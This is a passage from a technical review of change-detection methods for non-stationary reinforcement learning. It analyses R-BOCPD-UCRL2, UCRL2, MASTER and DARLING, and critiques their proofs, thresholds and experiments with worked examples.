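| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Deleting the data led to the fastest recovery, but restarting the model did about as well later. Yang's explanation is that the change affects how the robot moves, not how its observations relate to its state, so much of what the network has learned remains useful. The comparison covers only the response to a new context, so it does not test MBCD's main advantage, the ability to recall a complete model and policy when an old context returns.

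Deleting old data hurt performance when the change was milder. With gravity raised by half, the agent that did nothing recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that deleted its old data levelled off at about 716. Yang suggests matching the amount of data deleted to the size of the change.

*ARCADE* (2025), a method for controlling robots, also keeps the representation it learned offline. Online, it updates only a Bayesian model of the dynamics, with a rule for recovering after abrupt changes. Its regret against the best piecewise-stationary model in hindsight grows logarithmically with time and linearly with the number of changes. Fixing the representation avoids the drift of a network that is still learning, but the agent depends on a representation learned before it met the new conditions.

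## Bayesian change detection joined to optimistic exploration

In an environment with few states and actions, an agent can learn the dynamics without neural networks by counting how often each next state follows each state-action pair. The errors of such counts are well understood, and *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) uses this to derive guarantees for an algorithm called R-BOCPD-UCRL2. The algorithm combines a Bayesian change detector with UCRL2, a standard algorithm for exploring an unknown MDP, and restarts learning when the detector raises an alarm.

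### A running set of hypotheses

The detector is a variant of Bayesian online change-point detection. Adams and MacKay introduced this method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) for data such as stock returns and measurements from oil wells. Fearnhead and Liu reached the same method independently, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013).

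The method keeps one hypothesis for every time at which the current segment may have begun, and gives each a weight. When a new observation arrives, the detector updates the weights:

1. Each hypothesis predicts the observation from the data since its own starting time only.
2. The detector multiplies the hypothesis's weight by the probability that it gave to what actually happened.
3. Every hypothesis passes a fraction H of its weight to a new hypothesis, that a segment has just begun, and keeps the rest.

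The fraction H is the hazard rate, the assumed probability of a change at each step. If changes come every 250 steps on average, H is 1/250. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability of each starting time. The computation per step grows with the length of the record, so Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely hypotheses.

Proving anything about this detector's delay is hard because a new hypothesis inherits weight from all the older ones, which inherited theirs in the same way. Its weight is therefore a sum over every way of cutting the past into segments. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay* (Alami, Maillard and Féraud, 2020) simplifies the method for binary data. There, a new hypothesis inherits weight only from the oldest one, which is that nothing has changed since the last restart. The detector raises an alarm as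 soon as any hypothesis with a later starting time has more weight than the oldest, then discards its data and restarts.

### The restart rule for several next states

The 2023 paper extends this detector to outcomes with O possible values, such as the next state in an MDP with O states. Each hypothesis uses the Laplace predictor. If it has seen n outcomes, n_o of which were state o, it gives state o a probability of

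(n_o + 1) / (n + O)

With no data, every state has probability 1/O. Multiplying the successive predictions over a whole segment gives

M = (O − 1)! · n_1! · n_2! ⋯ n_O! / (n + O − 1)!

If r is the time of the last restart and t the present, the detector raises an alarm when some starting time s satisfies

η · M(x_r, …, x_{s−1}) · M(x_s, …, x_t) > M(x_r, …, x_t)

The factor η is less than 1 and serves as the hazard rate. The rule resembles the GLR detector, except that M averages over all possible distributions for a segment instead of using the best-fitting one.

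Suppose the van that drives from a depot to site A or site B reaches A on its first four trips and B on the next three. There are three states, so O = 3. The table compares the hypothesis that nothing has changed with the hypothesis that a new segment began on the fifth trip. Alami and colleagues recommend setting η to about 1/n, where n is the number of observations since the restart.

| Trip | Destination | Old hypothesis's prediction for B | New hypothesis's prediction for B | M for one segment | Product of M for two segments | Ratio | Ratio × 1/n |
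|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | B | 1/7 | 1/3 | 1/105 | 1/45 | 2.3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/420 | 1/90 | 4.7 | 0.78 |
| 7 | B | 1/3 | 3/5 | 1/1,260 | 1/150 | 8.4 | 1.20 |

The last column passes 1 on the seventh trip, so the detector raises an alarm. The predicted probability of B rises under both hypotheses, but it rises faster under the new one because that estimate includes no trips to A. The restart takes effect from the eighth trip, so the agent also discards the three trips to B that revealed the change.

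### False alarms and delay

Alami and colleagues prove that if η is small enough, the probability of any false alarm before the next change is at most δ. Setting η = 1/n does not meet this condition, though they say it does. It doesn't depend on δ, so it can't keep the probability of a false alarm below whatever level the user chooses. If the van had always gone to A or B with equal probability, 4 of the 128 possible sequences of seven trips, or 3%, would already have set off an alarm by the seventh.

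The theorem requires η to be much smaller than 1/n. For three states, δ = 0.05 and 100 observations split in the middle, η must be below about 10⁻⁷, whereas 1/n is 0.01. When the change is obvious, the smaller η delays detection only slightly. After 50 trips to A, the detector restarts on the second trip to B with η = 1/n, and on the seventh with the largest η that the theorem permits.

For the delay, they first prove a lower bound. Any detector that keeps the false-alarm probability below δ has an expected delay of at least about

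log(1/δ) / KL(new ‖ old)

when δ is small and the segment before the change is long. Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the bound has the same form as Lorden's bound for CUSUM.

They guarantee a delay of about 2 log(1/η) / Σ_o Δ_o² for their own detector, where Δ_o is the change in the probability of state o. They conclude from Pinsker's inequality that this delay has the same order as the lower bound. But the inequality only bounds KL from below, by a constant times the squared differences, so KL can be much larger and the lower bound on delay much smaller. For example, if the chance of a breakdown rises from 0.001 to 0.05, 1/KL is about 7 and 2/ΣΔ² is about 416. The proof therefore doesn't show that the delay is optimal for changes in rare events. The detector may still be fast in such cases, since its weights are likelihoods and the squared differences appear only in the proof.

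### UCRL2 and the diameter

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced UCRL2, the base learner, which follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent estimates the expected reward and transition probabilities of each state-action pair from its observations, and puts a confidence region around each estimate. Any MDP inside all these regions is plausible. The agent finds the plausible MDP with the highest achievable average reward and follows the best policy for it. This policy earns a high reward if that MDP is close to the true one, and otherwise collects data that shrink the confidence regions.

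For the transition probabilities of a pair with N visits at time t, the region contains every distribution whose total absolute difference from the estimate is at most

√(14 · O · log(2At/δ) / N)

where A is the number of actions. This is a wide margin. Suppose half of 100 patches have succeeded by step 10,000, and δ = 0.05. The permitted difference is then 1.95 out of a possible 2, so every success rate from 0 to 1 is still plausible. UCRL2 plans as if patches always worked, and goes on patching.

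The agent keeps each policy for one episode, whose length varies. An episode ends when the agent has visited some state-action pair as many times during the episode as in all the time before it. Episodes therefore tend to get longer as data accumulate.

The regret depends on how hard it is to move between the states of the MDP, which Jaksch and colleagues measure by the diameter D. For each ordered pair of states, they take the average number of steps that the fastest policy needs to get from the first to the second, and D is the largest of these averages. The diameter of the machine is 10, because it breaks down after ten steps on average and the technician repairs it in one. If it broke down only once in 1,000 steps, the diameter would be 1,000, even though the agent has no reason to reach the broken state.

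With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps in a fixed MDP is at most

34 · D · O · √(AT log(T/δ))

Regret here is the shortfall from the optimal average reward, with rewards between 0 and 1. Jaksch and colleagues also show that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(DOAT).

The same paper gives an early method for changing environments. If the process consists of K constant segments and the agent knows K, it restarts UCRL2 at steps i³/K², rounded up, for i = 1, 2, 3, … The regret is then at most 65 · K^{1/3} T^{2/3} · DO√(A log(T/δ)). With ten segments in 50,000 steps, the agent restarts about 170 times, and the last restarts are almost 900 steps apart. It restarts far more often than the environment changes because it doesn't know when the changes occur. *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaces this schedule with one based on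 the total variation in rewards and transitions, which the agent must also know.

### One detector for each state-action pair

R-BOCPD-UCRL2 resets its counts in response to alarms instead of following the schedule. It runs one detector for every state-action pair and, after each step, tests for a change at the pair just visited. An alarm from any detector resets the counts for all pairs, so if the agent detects that patches have improved, it also loses its counts for the technician.

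The printed algorithm passes the full sequence of visited states to each detector. This must be a slip, because the mix of visited states changes whenever the policy does, as in the solar-panel example. Each detector has to use only the next states that followed its own state-action pair.

The detectors also do not use rewards. If the technician's fee doubles and nothing else changes, no detector can register the change, although Alami and colleagues say that their method handles arbitrary changes in rewards.

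Their regret bound is of order

DO√(ATK log(T/δ)) + K log(K/δ) / min KL

where D is the largest diameter of any segment, and the minimum is over all changes. K is the number of changes, but it includes the end of the run, so a process that never changes has K = 1.

The first term is the regret from learning K models from scratch. UCRL2's regret in a segment of length T/K is of order √(T/K), so K segments add up to √(TK). This is smaller than with scheduled restarts by a factor of (T/K)^{1/6}, or about four for ten segments in 50,000 steps. Alami and colleagues present their bound as the first of order √T for this problem, but a bound of that order had already been claimed in the published analysis of the MASTER algorithm, without knowledge of the number of changes.

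The second term accounts for the reward lost to detection delays. The proof assumes that the agent loses the maximum reward of 1 at every step between a change and its alarm. This makes the bound looser for small changes, where the true loss is usually smaller. With K = 10 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 275 (ignoring constants) if the least visible change raises the success rate of a patch from 0.5 to 0.8. If it raises the rate only to 0.51, the term is about 265,000, although the optimal policy stays the same. If only the rewards change, KL is zero and the bound is infinite.

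The constants are also large. No agent can lose more than T, but with two states, two actions, a diameter of 10 and K = 10, the first term exceeds T until T reaches about 200 million steps.

### Visits that the proof takes for granted

The proof for R-BOCPD-UCRL2 divides each segment into the steps before and after the alarm. For the steps before the alarm, it uses the delay theorem, which applies to a single stream of independent observations arriving one per step. *A Risk-Averse Framework for Non-Stationary Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023), which uses the same kind of detector, defines the delay as the number of samples needed to detect a change. The proof treats this number as a number of time steps, although the detector for a state-action pair receives data only when the agent visits that pair.

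The true delay can be far longer, because UCRL2 chooses which pairs to visit. Suppose that after about a million steps the agent has called the technician 80,000 times, has patched often enough to rule out patching, and begins another episode of calling. The episode lasts until the number of calls doubles, which takes about 880,000 steps. If patches improve to a success rate of 0.8 just after the episode starts, the agent never patches during the episode, so the detector for patching gets no data and the agent loses about 22,000 units of reward. This loss grows in proportion to the time already elapsed, so with changes at such moments it would eventually exceed any bound of order √T.

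The algorithm has no forced exploration, which Gerogiannis and colleagues consider essential in changing environments. Optimism provides some exploration, since the confidence regions widen slowly with log t and can make a neglected action attractive again. But the proof has no condition on how often the agent visits each state-action pair, so it supports the regret bound only when the agent keeps visiting a pair that has changed.

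Like the GLR detector, this detector needs enough observations from before the change, and the proof measures these by the length of the whole segment instead of by visits to the state-action pair.

Two smaller gaps concern false alarms. The proof allows a false-alarm probability of δ/(8K) in each segment, as if there were one detector instead of OA. Dividing this level by OA would fix the problem and add only a logarithmic term to the delay. Setting the level at δ/(8K) also requires the agent to know K, so the version with the guarantee is not prior-free. The guarantee doesn't cover the version with η = 1/n, which doesn't need K.

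### Simulations

Alami and colleagues tested the algorithm on random MDPs of various sizes, with 50,000 steps per run and 100 runs for each size. At random change points, they drew new transition probabilities and rewards, with both large and small changes. They compared five other learners:

- an oracle that restarts UCRL2 exactly at each change
- ordinary UCRL2, which never restarts
- UCRL2 with scheduled restarts and a known number of changes
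- UCRL2 with a sliding window
- UCRL2 with a sliding window and wider confidence regions, which make it more optimistic

R-BOCPD-UCRL2 earned more reward than all of them except the oracle, which it nearly matched. The results appear only as curves of cumulative reward.

The sliding windows may have been too long to be useful. The first window algorithm set its window length with a theoretical formula that depends on the diameter, and Alami and colleagues searched for the diameter that gave the most reward. With five states, five actions, a diameter of 3, K = 10 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 47,000 steps, nearly the whole run. With that window, the baseline would discard almost no data, though the search may have found a shorter one.

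The simulations probably didn't test the gap in the proof. In an MDP of that size, the confidence region for a state-action pair contains every possible transition distribution until the agent has visited the pair about 240 times. With a change every 5,000 steps, the agent visits each of the 25 pairs only 200 times on average between changes. UCRL2 would still be exploring widely when the next change came, so few pairs would go unvisited for long. Unvisited pairs become a problem when segments are long enough for the learner to settle on a policy.

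## Detecting a change by lost reward: the MASTER algorithm

R-BOCPD-UCRL2 looks for changes at each state-action pair, so it gets no data on pairs that its agent has stopped visiting. MASTER, the algorithm in Wei and Luo's *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021), monitors the reward instead. It runs a base learner and checks whether the learner still collects as much reward as its guarantee for a stationary environment implies. MASTER gathers data on neglected actions by starting new copies of the base learner at random times, each of which explores from scratch.

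MASTER does not depend on the details of the decision process, so the same wrapper works for both bandits and episodic MDPs. In each round t, the learner picks a policy π and receives a reward between 0 and 1 with mean f_t(π). A round is one pull of an arm in a bandit and a whole episode in an episodic MDP, where the reward is the episode's total, rescaled.

### What the base learner must provide

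At the start of every round, the base learner must output an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward. In a stationary environment, two conditions must hold with high probability:

- The estimate is never below the expected reward of the best policy.
- Over the first t rounds, the average estimate exceeds the average reward by at most ρ(t).

Together, the conditions imply that the learner's average regret after t rounds is at most ρ(t), which is typically a constant divided by √t. If the environment drifts slightly, they may fail by an amount that depends on the total drift so far.

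Algorithms that follow the principle of optimism already produce such an estimate. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, adds to each arm's average reward a bonus that shrinks as the agent pulls the arm more often. It then pulls the arm with the highest total, and that total serves as the estimate. Wei and Luo believe that all optimistic algorithms qualify. MASTER also needs the function ρ, including its constants, because its tests use ρ to set their thresholds.

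### Copies of different lengths

MASTER works in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds and goes back to a block of one round after an alarm. One copy of the base learner covers each block of 2^n rounds. MASTER also divides the block into slots of every shorter length 2^m, down to single rounds, and schedules a new copy in each slot with probability ρ(2^n)/ρ(2^m). The table shows a block of 16 rounds with ρ proportional to 1/√t.

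| Length of copy | Slots | Chance of a copy in each slot | Expected copies | Expected copies × √length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.35 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |

The copies overlap, but the agent can follow only one policy at a time, so in each round only the shortest scheduled copy acts and learns from the result. The longer copies pause and later resume where they left off. In an example by Wei and Luo with 16 rounds, the longest copy acts in round 1, pauses for eight rounds while shorter copies act, and then acts for three more.

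Short copies take priority so that a long copy doesn't delay the detection of a large change, which shows up within a few rounds. Detecting a small change requires a longer copy.

The last column of the table shows the reason for these probabilities. A copy's regret grows with the square root of its length, so the copies of each length together add about the same regret. Running all n + 1 lengths therefore multiplies the regret of a single learner by roughly n + 1, which is only logarithmic in the block length. But the longest copy chooses the policy in 7% of the rounds in a 16-round block, on average, and in about 4% in a very long one. Even if nothing changes, MASTER mostly follows copies that started partway through the block.

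### The two tests

MASTER keeps the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block, U. In a stationary environment, no policy should earn more than U on average. The tests allow for noise and for the cost of learning through an inflated version of the base learner's bound:

ρ̂(t) = 6 (log₂T + 1) log(T/δ) ρ(t)

Here T is the total number of rounds, δ is the permitted probability of failure and log is the natural logarithm. MASTER raises an alarm and restarts in either of two cases:

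- **Test 1:** a copy of length 2^m has just ended, and the average reward during its span was at least U + 9ρ̂(2^m).
- **Test 2:** over the t rounds since the block began, the average estimate exceeds the average reward by at least 3ρ̂(t).

For example, suppose policy A earns 0.6 on average, policy B earns 0.4, and the learner has settled on A.

| Change | What happens | Test that can detect it |
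|---|---|---|
| A falls to 0.3 | The learner earns 0.3 while its estimate is still about 0.6 | Test 2 |
| B rises to 0.9 | Older copies stay with A, but a new copy tries both, settles on B and earns almost 0.9 | Test 1 |
| A rises to 0.9 | Copies earn more than the lowest earlier estimate | Test 1 |
| B falls to 0.2 | The learner continues to earn 0.6 | Neither |

The rise in B is the hard case to detect, because a learner that never tries B sees no change in its reward. Ideally, MASTER would run an old and a new copy side by side and compare their rewards, but only one can act at a time, so it compares the new copy's reward with the recorded estimate U.

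MASTER does not need to detect the fall in B, which leaves the best policy and its reward unchanged. Its tests can also respond to some losses that a test of the optimal Q-function would miss. If a new road takes the van to an equally good site and the van idles there, the optimal Q-function does not change, but the lost reward counts towards Test 2. However, Test 1 can react when all rewards double, even though the best policy stays the same.

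Unlike the simple reward detectors described earlier, MASTER does not flag the agent's learning as a change. In the solar-panel example, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.95 as the agent improves. An optimistic estimate would have been at least 0.95 from the start, so this rise would not trigger Test 1.

### The claimed regret

Wei and Luo measure change in two ways. L is the number of stationary segments, or one more than the number of changes. Δ is the total amount of change, summed over rounds, where the change between two rounds is at least the largest shift in any policy's expected reward. Ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the problem, they claim that the dynamic regret is at most

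min{ √(LT), Δ^{1/3} T^{2/3} + √T }

without knowledge of L or Δ. With ten segments in a million rounds, the first expression is about 3,200. If the environment instead drifts a little in every round, L equals T and the first expression is useless. The second still gives about 8,900 if the drift totals 0.5.

Earlier methods with fixed windows or restart schedules achieved regret of at best L^{1/3}T^{2/3}, even when they knew L, because of a trade-off in how often to restart. A learner that restarts every W rounds has regret of order √W between restarts, or T/√W overall. It can also lose up to W after each change, or LW overall. The two terms are equal when W = (T/L)^{2/3}, and each is then L^{1/3}T^{2/3}. For ten segments in a million rounds, W is about 2,150 and the regret about 21,500, nearly seven times √(LT). MASTER avoids this trade-off if its alarms work, because it then restarts about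 as often as the environment changes.

The claim is weaker for infinite-horizon MDPs, in which the process never restarts. The base learner in this setting is a modified UCRL2, whose regret bound depends on the diameter of the MDP. Since the tests use this bound, MASTER must be given the largest diameter, D.

| Known in advance | Claimed regret |
|---|---|
| D | min{√(LT), Δ^{1/3}T^{2/3} + √T} |
| L | √(LT) |
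| Δ | Δ^{1/3}T^{2/3} + √T |
| None of these | The bound for known D, plus T^{3/4} |

If D is unknown, MASTER starts with a low estimate. An estimate that is too low can make the base learner signal a restart in a fairly stable environment. If L or Δ is known, MASTER can detect when there have been too many restarts and double the estimate. Otherwise, it needs an extra layer of learning to choose its settings, which adds the T^{3/4} term. For a million rounds, this term is about 31,600, ten times √(LT) when there are ten segments.

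### Why the tests cannot fire at ordinary horizons

Wei and Luo reported no experiments. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024; published at AISTATS 2025) showed that MASTER's tests cannot detect anything in runs of practical length.

The argument takes only a few lines. Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the difference that Test 1 examines is at most 1. The test therefore requires 9ρ̂(2^m) to be at most 1. No copy is longer than T, and Wei and Luo assume that ρ(t) is at least 1/√t and never increases, so ρ(2^m) is at least 1/√T. Since 9 × 6 = 54, Test 1 can fire only if

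√T ≥ 54 (log₂T + 1) log(T/δ)

Even with δ close to 1, which would make the guarantee worthless, T must be at least 1,246,257,461. For T = 100,000, the threshold of Test 1 is at least 34.6, but the quantity compared with it cannot exceed 1.

Gerogiannis and colleagues give the limit of 1.24 billion rounds for the two tests together, but it applies only to Test 1. The constant in Test 2 is 3 × 6 = 18, so the same calculation gives a minimum of about 80 million rounds. At 100,000 rounds, Test 2's threshold is at least 11.5.

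All these figures assume the most favourable case, which is a reward of 1 and an estimate of 0 for Test 1, and the reverse for Test 2. More realistic assumptions raise the minimum for Test 1 considerably:

| Assumption | Minimum number of rounds |
|---|---|
| Most favourable case | 1.25 billion |
| δ = 1/T | 6.8 billion |
| Two-armed bandit, with the bound ρ for UCB1 | 143 billion |
| Difference of at most 0.1 | 313 billion |
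| Difference of at most 0.025 | 8 trillion |

The last row corresponds to the machine whose patches improve from a 50% to an 80% success rate, if each round is a long shift and the reward is the average per step. This improvement raises the best achievable reward from 0.864 to 0.889. For tabular MDPs, Gerogiannis and colleagues later put the minimum at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes, which would take about 460,000 years at a million episodes a second.

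Test 1 would still not be useful in a run of the minimum length, because only a copy as long as the whole run could trigger it, and only in the last round. Even in a run of a trillion rounds, copies shorter than about 3.7 billion rounds could not trigger it.

The regret bound has a similar problem. Regret can never exceed T, but with its constants and logarithms restored, the bound is at least

24 (log₂T + 1) log(T) √T (1 + 15 log T)

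This exceeds T until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴. For 100,000 rounds it is about 267 million.

Large constants are common in this field but often harmless in practice. The bound for R-BOCPD-UCRL2 is also trivial for ordinary run lengths, yet its detector can react within a few observations because it compares likelihoods. MASTER, however, uses the constants from its regret analysis as alarm thresholds, so a loose analysis makes the algorithm less sensitive to change. A tighter analysis could therefore improve the algorithm as well as the bound. A user could also set lower thresholds by simulation, as is possible for CUSUM, but the proof would no longer apply.

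### The bandit experiments

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested MASTER on five-armed bandits for up to 100,000 steps and averaged the results of 4,000 runs. They set its block length to the whole horizon so that it would not restart just because a block had ended. In one set of problems, a random number of arms changed their mean reward by 0.1 to 0.4 at each change point. In a harder set, the worst arm became the best, with a lead of only 0.005 to 0.05.

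They compared MASTER with learners that restart when a GLR detector raises an alarm. One of these, GLRklUCB, uses forced exploration. Another, QCD+UCB, tests only the rewards that UCB1 collects. The table gives the average number of alarms in 100,000 steps when the changes were evenly spaced.

| True changes | MASTER | GLRklUCB, large changes | QCD+UCB, large changes | GLRklUCB, small leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
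| 10 | 0 | 8.3 | 9 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 0 | 69 | 83 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 137 | 149 | 84 |
| 3,163 | 0 | 98 | 84 | 148 |

MASTER raised no alarms in any of the 24 settings, as the calculation predicts. The GLR detectors raised about as many alarms as there were changes when the changes were large and rare. With a change every 32 steps, they had too little data between changes to detect more than a few per cent of them. The table counts alarms, so it does not show how many were false.

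Without working tests, MASTER amounts to a learner that restarts at random and sometimes resumes an old copy. On the problems with large changes, its regret was close to that of a learner that restarted with probability 0.05 at every step. A baseline that also restarted at random, but at a rate based on the known frequency of changes, consistently beat MASTER. The learners with GLR detectors did best overall.

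The detectors without forced exploration did better than GLRklUCB on the problems with large changes, although they can miss an improvement in an arm that is rarely played. This does not show that forced exploration is unnecessary, because several arms often changed at once in these problems, and the arm in use was often among them. UCB1 also never stops playing any arm completely.

MASTER took about 3.3 seconds per run in every setting. QCD+UCB took between 0.07 and 2.2 seconds. GLRklUCB was faster than MASTER when changes were frequent but took up to 6 seconds when they were rare and its records grew long.

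These experiments show that MASTER fails with its published thresholds, but they do not test whether its design would work with lower ones. Gerogiannis and colleagues changed the design instead. Their bandit method in *DAL* (2025) looks for shifts in the rewards of selected actions, which it collects by forced exploration. A later version of the paper reports gains over other methods in nine bandit settings.

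### The disputed step in the proof

In April 2026, Gerogiannis and colleagues also disputed MASTER's asymptotic guarantee, which could be valid even if the algorithm is useless at practical horizons. In an appendix to the paper that introduced their own algorithm, DARLING, they argued that the proof for MASTER contains an error in Lemma 17.

Lemma 17 bounds how long MASTER waits for a copy that can detect a change. Suppose the environment is stationary for a stretch, but the estimate has fallen below the best achievable reward by at least 12ρ̂(2^m). A new copy of length 2^m that starts and ends within this stretch will then trigger Test 1 with high probability. MASTER schedules a copy in each slot of this length independently with probability q = ρ(2^n)/ρ(2^m), so it should wait about 1/q slots on average. The lemma shows that the wait is very unlikely to exceed (2/q) log(T/δ) slots.

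The proof counts only slots that begin before the block ends. Gerogiannis and colleagues object that the end of the block depends on the coins, because a scheduled copy can trigger an alarm that ends it. They argue that, given that a slot begins before the end, its coin no longer has probability q and the coins are no longer independent. They add that dropping this condition would not help, because MASTER draws a new schedule with different slots after an alarm. They "doubt that there is an easy way to fix" the analysis.

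We can check whether the assumption matters with a small schedule. A block of eight rounds has four slots for copies of length 2, beginning at rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. With ρ proportional to 1/√t, each slot is filled with probability q = 1/2, so there are 16 equally likely schedules of these copies. Suppose the estimate is already too low when the block begins, and only the first copy of length 2 triggers an alarm, as it ends.

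| Slot begins at round | Chance of a copy | Chance if the block is still running at that round | Chance if the block lasts at least four more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Cannot happen |
| 7 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Cannot happen |

The four schedules out of 16 with no copy in the first two slots reach round 5. Two of these four have a copy in the third slot, so the chance of a copy there is still 1/2. The same holds for any slot, because whether the block is still running when a slot begins depends only on rewards from earlier rounds and on copies that began in them. MASTER draws the whole schedule when the block begins, but the coin for a later slot has no effect until that slot begins.

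Information about later rounds changes the probabilities, as the last column shows. If the block lasts well beyond the start of a slot, then probably no copy in that slot triggered an alarm. Wei and Luo's proof involves a condition of this kind but drops it before using the probability q, leaving only the condition in the third column, which is harmless. The coins need not be independent of the block's end, as long as each has probability q given everything that happened before its slot.

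The proof does contain a smaller error. It begins counting slots at the round where the estimate first falls too low. If a slot begins in that round, the estimate may depend on the slot's coin, because a new copy starts with a high estimate. The probability of a copy, given that the estimate is too low, can then differ from q. This can happen only once in each stationary stretch, and leaving out that slot adds regret no larger than terms already in the bound. The correction raises one constant in the regret bound for a block from 96 to 120 and does not affect the rate.

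The objection to Lemma 17 therefore seems mistaken, and the lemma needs only a minor correction. This conclusion covers only the disputed step of a long proof. Wei and Luo do not appear to have published a reply or a corrected proof.

The proof in *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) handles a similar step in a way that is harder to dispute. That algorithm also schedules extra exploration at random, and the proof bounds the effect of the schedule using only information available at the start of a block. The quantities in this step depend on the schedule and the block's starting round, but not on when an alarm ends the block.

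### Whether the rate is attainable

Even if the proof for MASTER were wrong, another algorithm might achieve the same rate. Wei and Luo acknowledge that specialised algorithms had already done so for multi-armed and contextual bandits in 2019, without prior knowledge. They extended the rate to other problems, including episodic MDPs, so the dispute over Lemma 17 matters most for those problems. DARLING has a guarantee of order √T for episodic MDPs, but unlike MASTER's, it assumes that changes are far enough apart and that random actions reach every state often enough.

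Other results also depend on the proof for MASTER. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can approximate MASTER, and bounds the network's regret by MASTER's regret plus an imitation error. If the proof holds, so does this use of it, but a network that imitates MASTER faithfully would, like MASTER, fail to detect changes in runs of ordinary length.

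For tabular episodic MDPs with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, MASTER's claimed regret is of order √(SAH⁵LT). The DARLING paper gives a lower bound of order √(SAH³NT) on the regret any algorithm can guarantee, where N is the number of changes. Both bounds grow at the same rate with the number of episodes and, when there are many changes, with the number of changes. They differ by a factor of about H, so for episodes of 20 steps the guarantee could in principle be up to 20 times better. For infinite-horizon MDPs, Wei and Luo left open whether any algorithm can achieve the optimal rate without knowing L, Δ or the largest diameter.

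## Detecting a change by scheduled probing: the DARLING algorithm

MASTER gathers data on neglected actions by starting new copies of its base learner at random times. A more direct method is to take neglected actions on a schedule and test the results for a change. DARLING, which Gerogiannis and colleagues published in April 2026, does this for episodic MDPs. Its design comes from earlier work on bandits, where the reasons for it are easiest to see.

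### Forced exploration in bandits

In the MASTER example, the learner settles on option A, which has an average reward of 0.6 a round, and neglects option B, which has an average reward of 0.4. If B's average rises to 0.9, the learner misses out on 0.3 a round without detecting the change.

Huang and colleagues add forced exploration to any suitable bandit algorithm and detector. After each restart, the agent works in cycles, pulling every arm once and then following the bandit algorithm for the rest of the cycle. The detector keeps a separate record of rewards for each arm. If it raises an alarm for any arm, the agent erases all its data and starts again. The bandit algorithm never receives the rewards from forced pulls. This wastes a little data, but it allows the algorithm's guarantee for stationary environments to be used unchanged in the proof.

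Huang and colleagues defend erasing everything even when only one arm has changed. They argue that finding out whether the best arm has changed takes about as much data as learning the best arm again, and they cite earlier experiments in which resetting only some arms had no clear advantage.

With many actions, forcing each one would take too long. DAL, the bandit method of Gerogiannis and colleagues, therefore forces only a small set of actions that together reveal any detectable change. If an agent picks three items out of twelve and sees the outcome of each, four choices cover all the items. If it sees only the sum of the three outcomes, it can miss a change in which one item rises by 0.1 and another in the same choice falls by 0.1. The agent must then force enough choices to work out the sum for every other choice. With eight items, this takes eight of the 56 possible triples.

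### How often to probe

The best probing rate balances the reward lost to probing before the change against the reward lost to slow detection after it. Suppose the agent tries B once every m rounds, B improves after T rounds, and the detector then needs 30 observations of B. Before the change, the agent loses 0.2 on each probe, or 0.2T/m in total. After the change, it waits 30m rounds for the alarm and loses 0.3 in each, or 9m in total.

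Loss = 0.2T/m + 9m

The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, at m = √(0.2T/9), and it is then 2√(1.8T).

| Rounds before the change | Rounds between probes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 | 268 |
| 1,000,000 | 149 | 2,683 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,491 | 26,833 |

The best probing rate is proportional to 1/√T and the loss to √T, so when T grows by a factor of 100, the rate falls by a factor of 10 and the loss grows by a factor of 10. A learner that never tries B would avoid the loss from probing, but its loss after the change would grow without limit.

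With N changes in T rounds, the same calculation gives a rate proportional to √(N/T). The agent doesn't know N, so DAL and DARLING use the number of restarts so far, which makes the rate proportional to √(k/T) between restart k − 1 and restart k. If each change causes one alarm, the rate never goes much above √(N/T), and the probes add at most about √(NT) to the loss. The delays add up to about √T · (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N), or roughly 2√(NT). Not knowing N therefore raises the loss only by a constant factor.

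### The algorithm

DARLING applies this idea to an MDP with S states, A actions and H steps per episode:

1. In most episodes, the base learner acts and learns as usual.
2. One episode in every 1/α_k (rounded up) is a probing episode, in which the agent picks every action at random. The base learner doesn't use the data.
3. At each step h of a probing episode, the agent adds the reward to a record for the current state, action and step. It also adds a 1 to the record for the next state that occurred and a 0 to the records for all the other possible next states.
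4. It runs a GLR detector on each record that has a new entry.
5. If any detector raises an alarm, the agent resets the base learner at the end of the episode and empties all the records.

For example, if a patch fails at step 3, the agent adds a 0 to the record for "patch at step 3, then working" and a 1 to the record for "patch at step 3, then broken". Each record covers only one state and action, which avoids the problem in the solar-panel example, where a change in the agent's own behaviour looked like a change in the environment.

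With ten states, two actions and five steps, there are 100 records of rewards and 1,000 of next states. The theorem therefore sets the false-alarm probability for each record below 1/T. In a run of 50,000 episodes, this keeps the probability of at least one false alarm across all the records below about 2% in each stationary segment.

The probing rate is

α_k = √(kSAH) / (2√T log²T)

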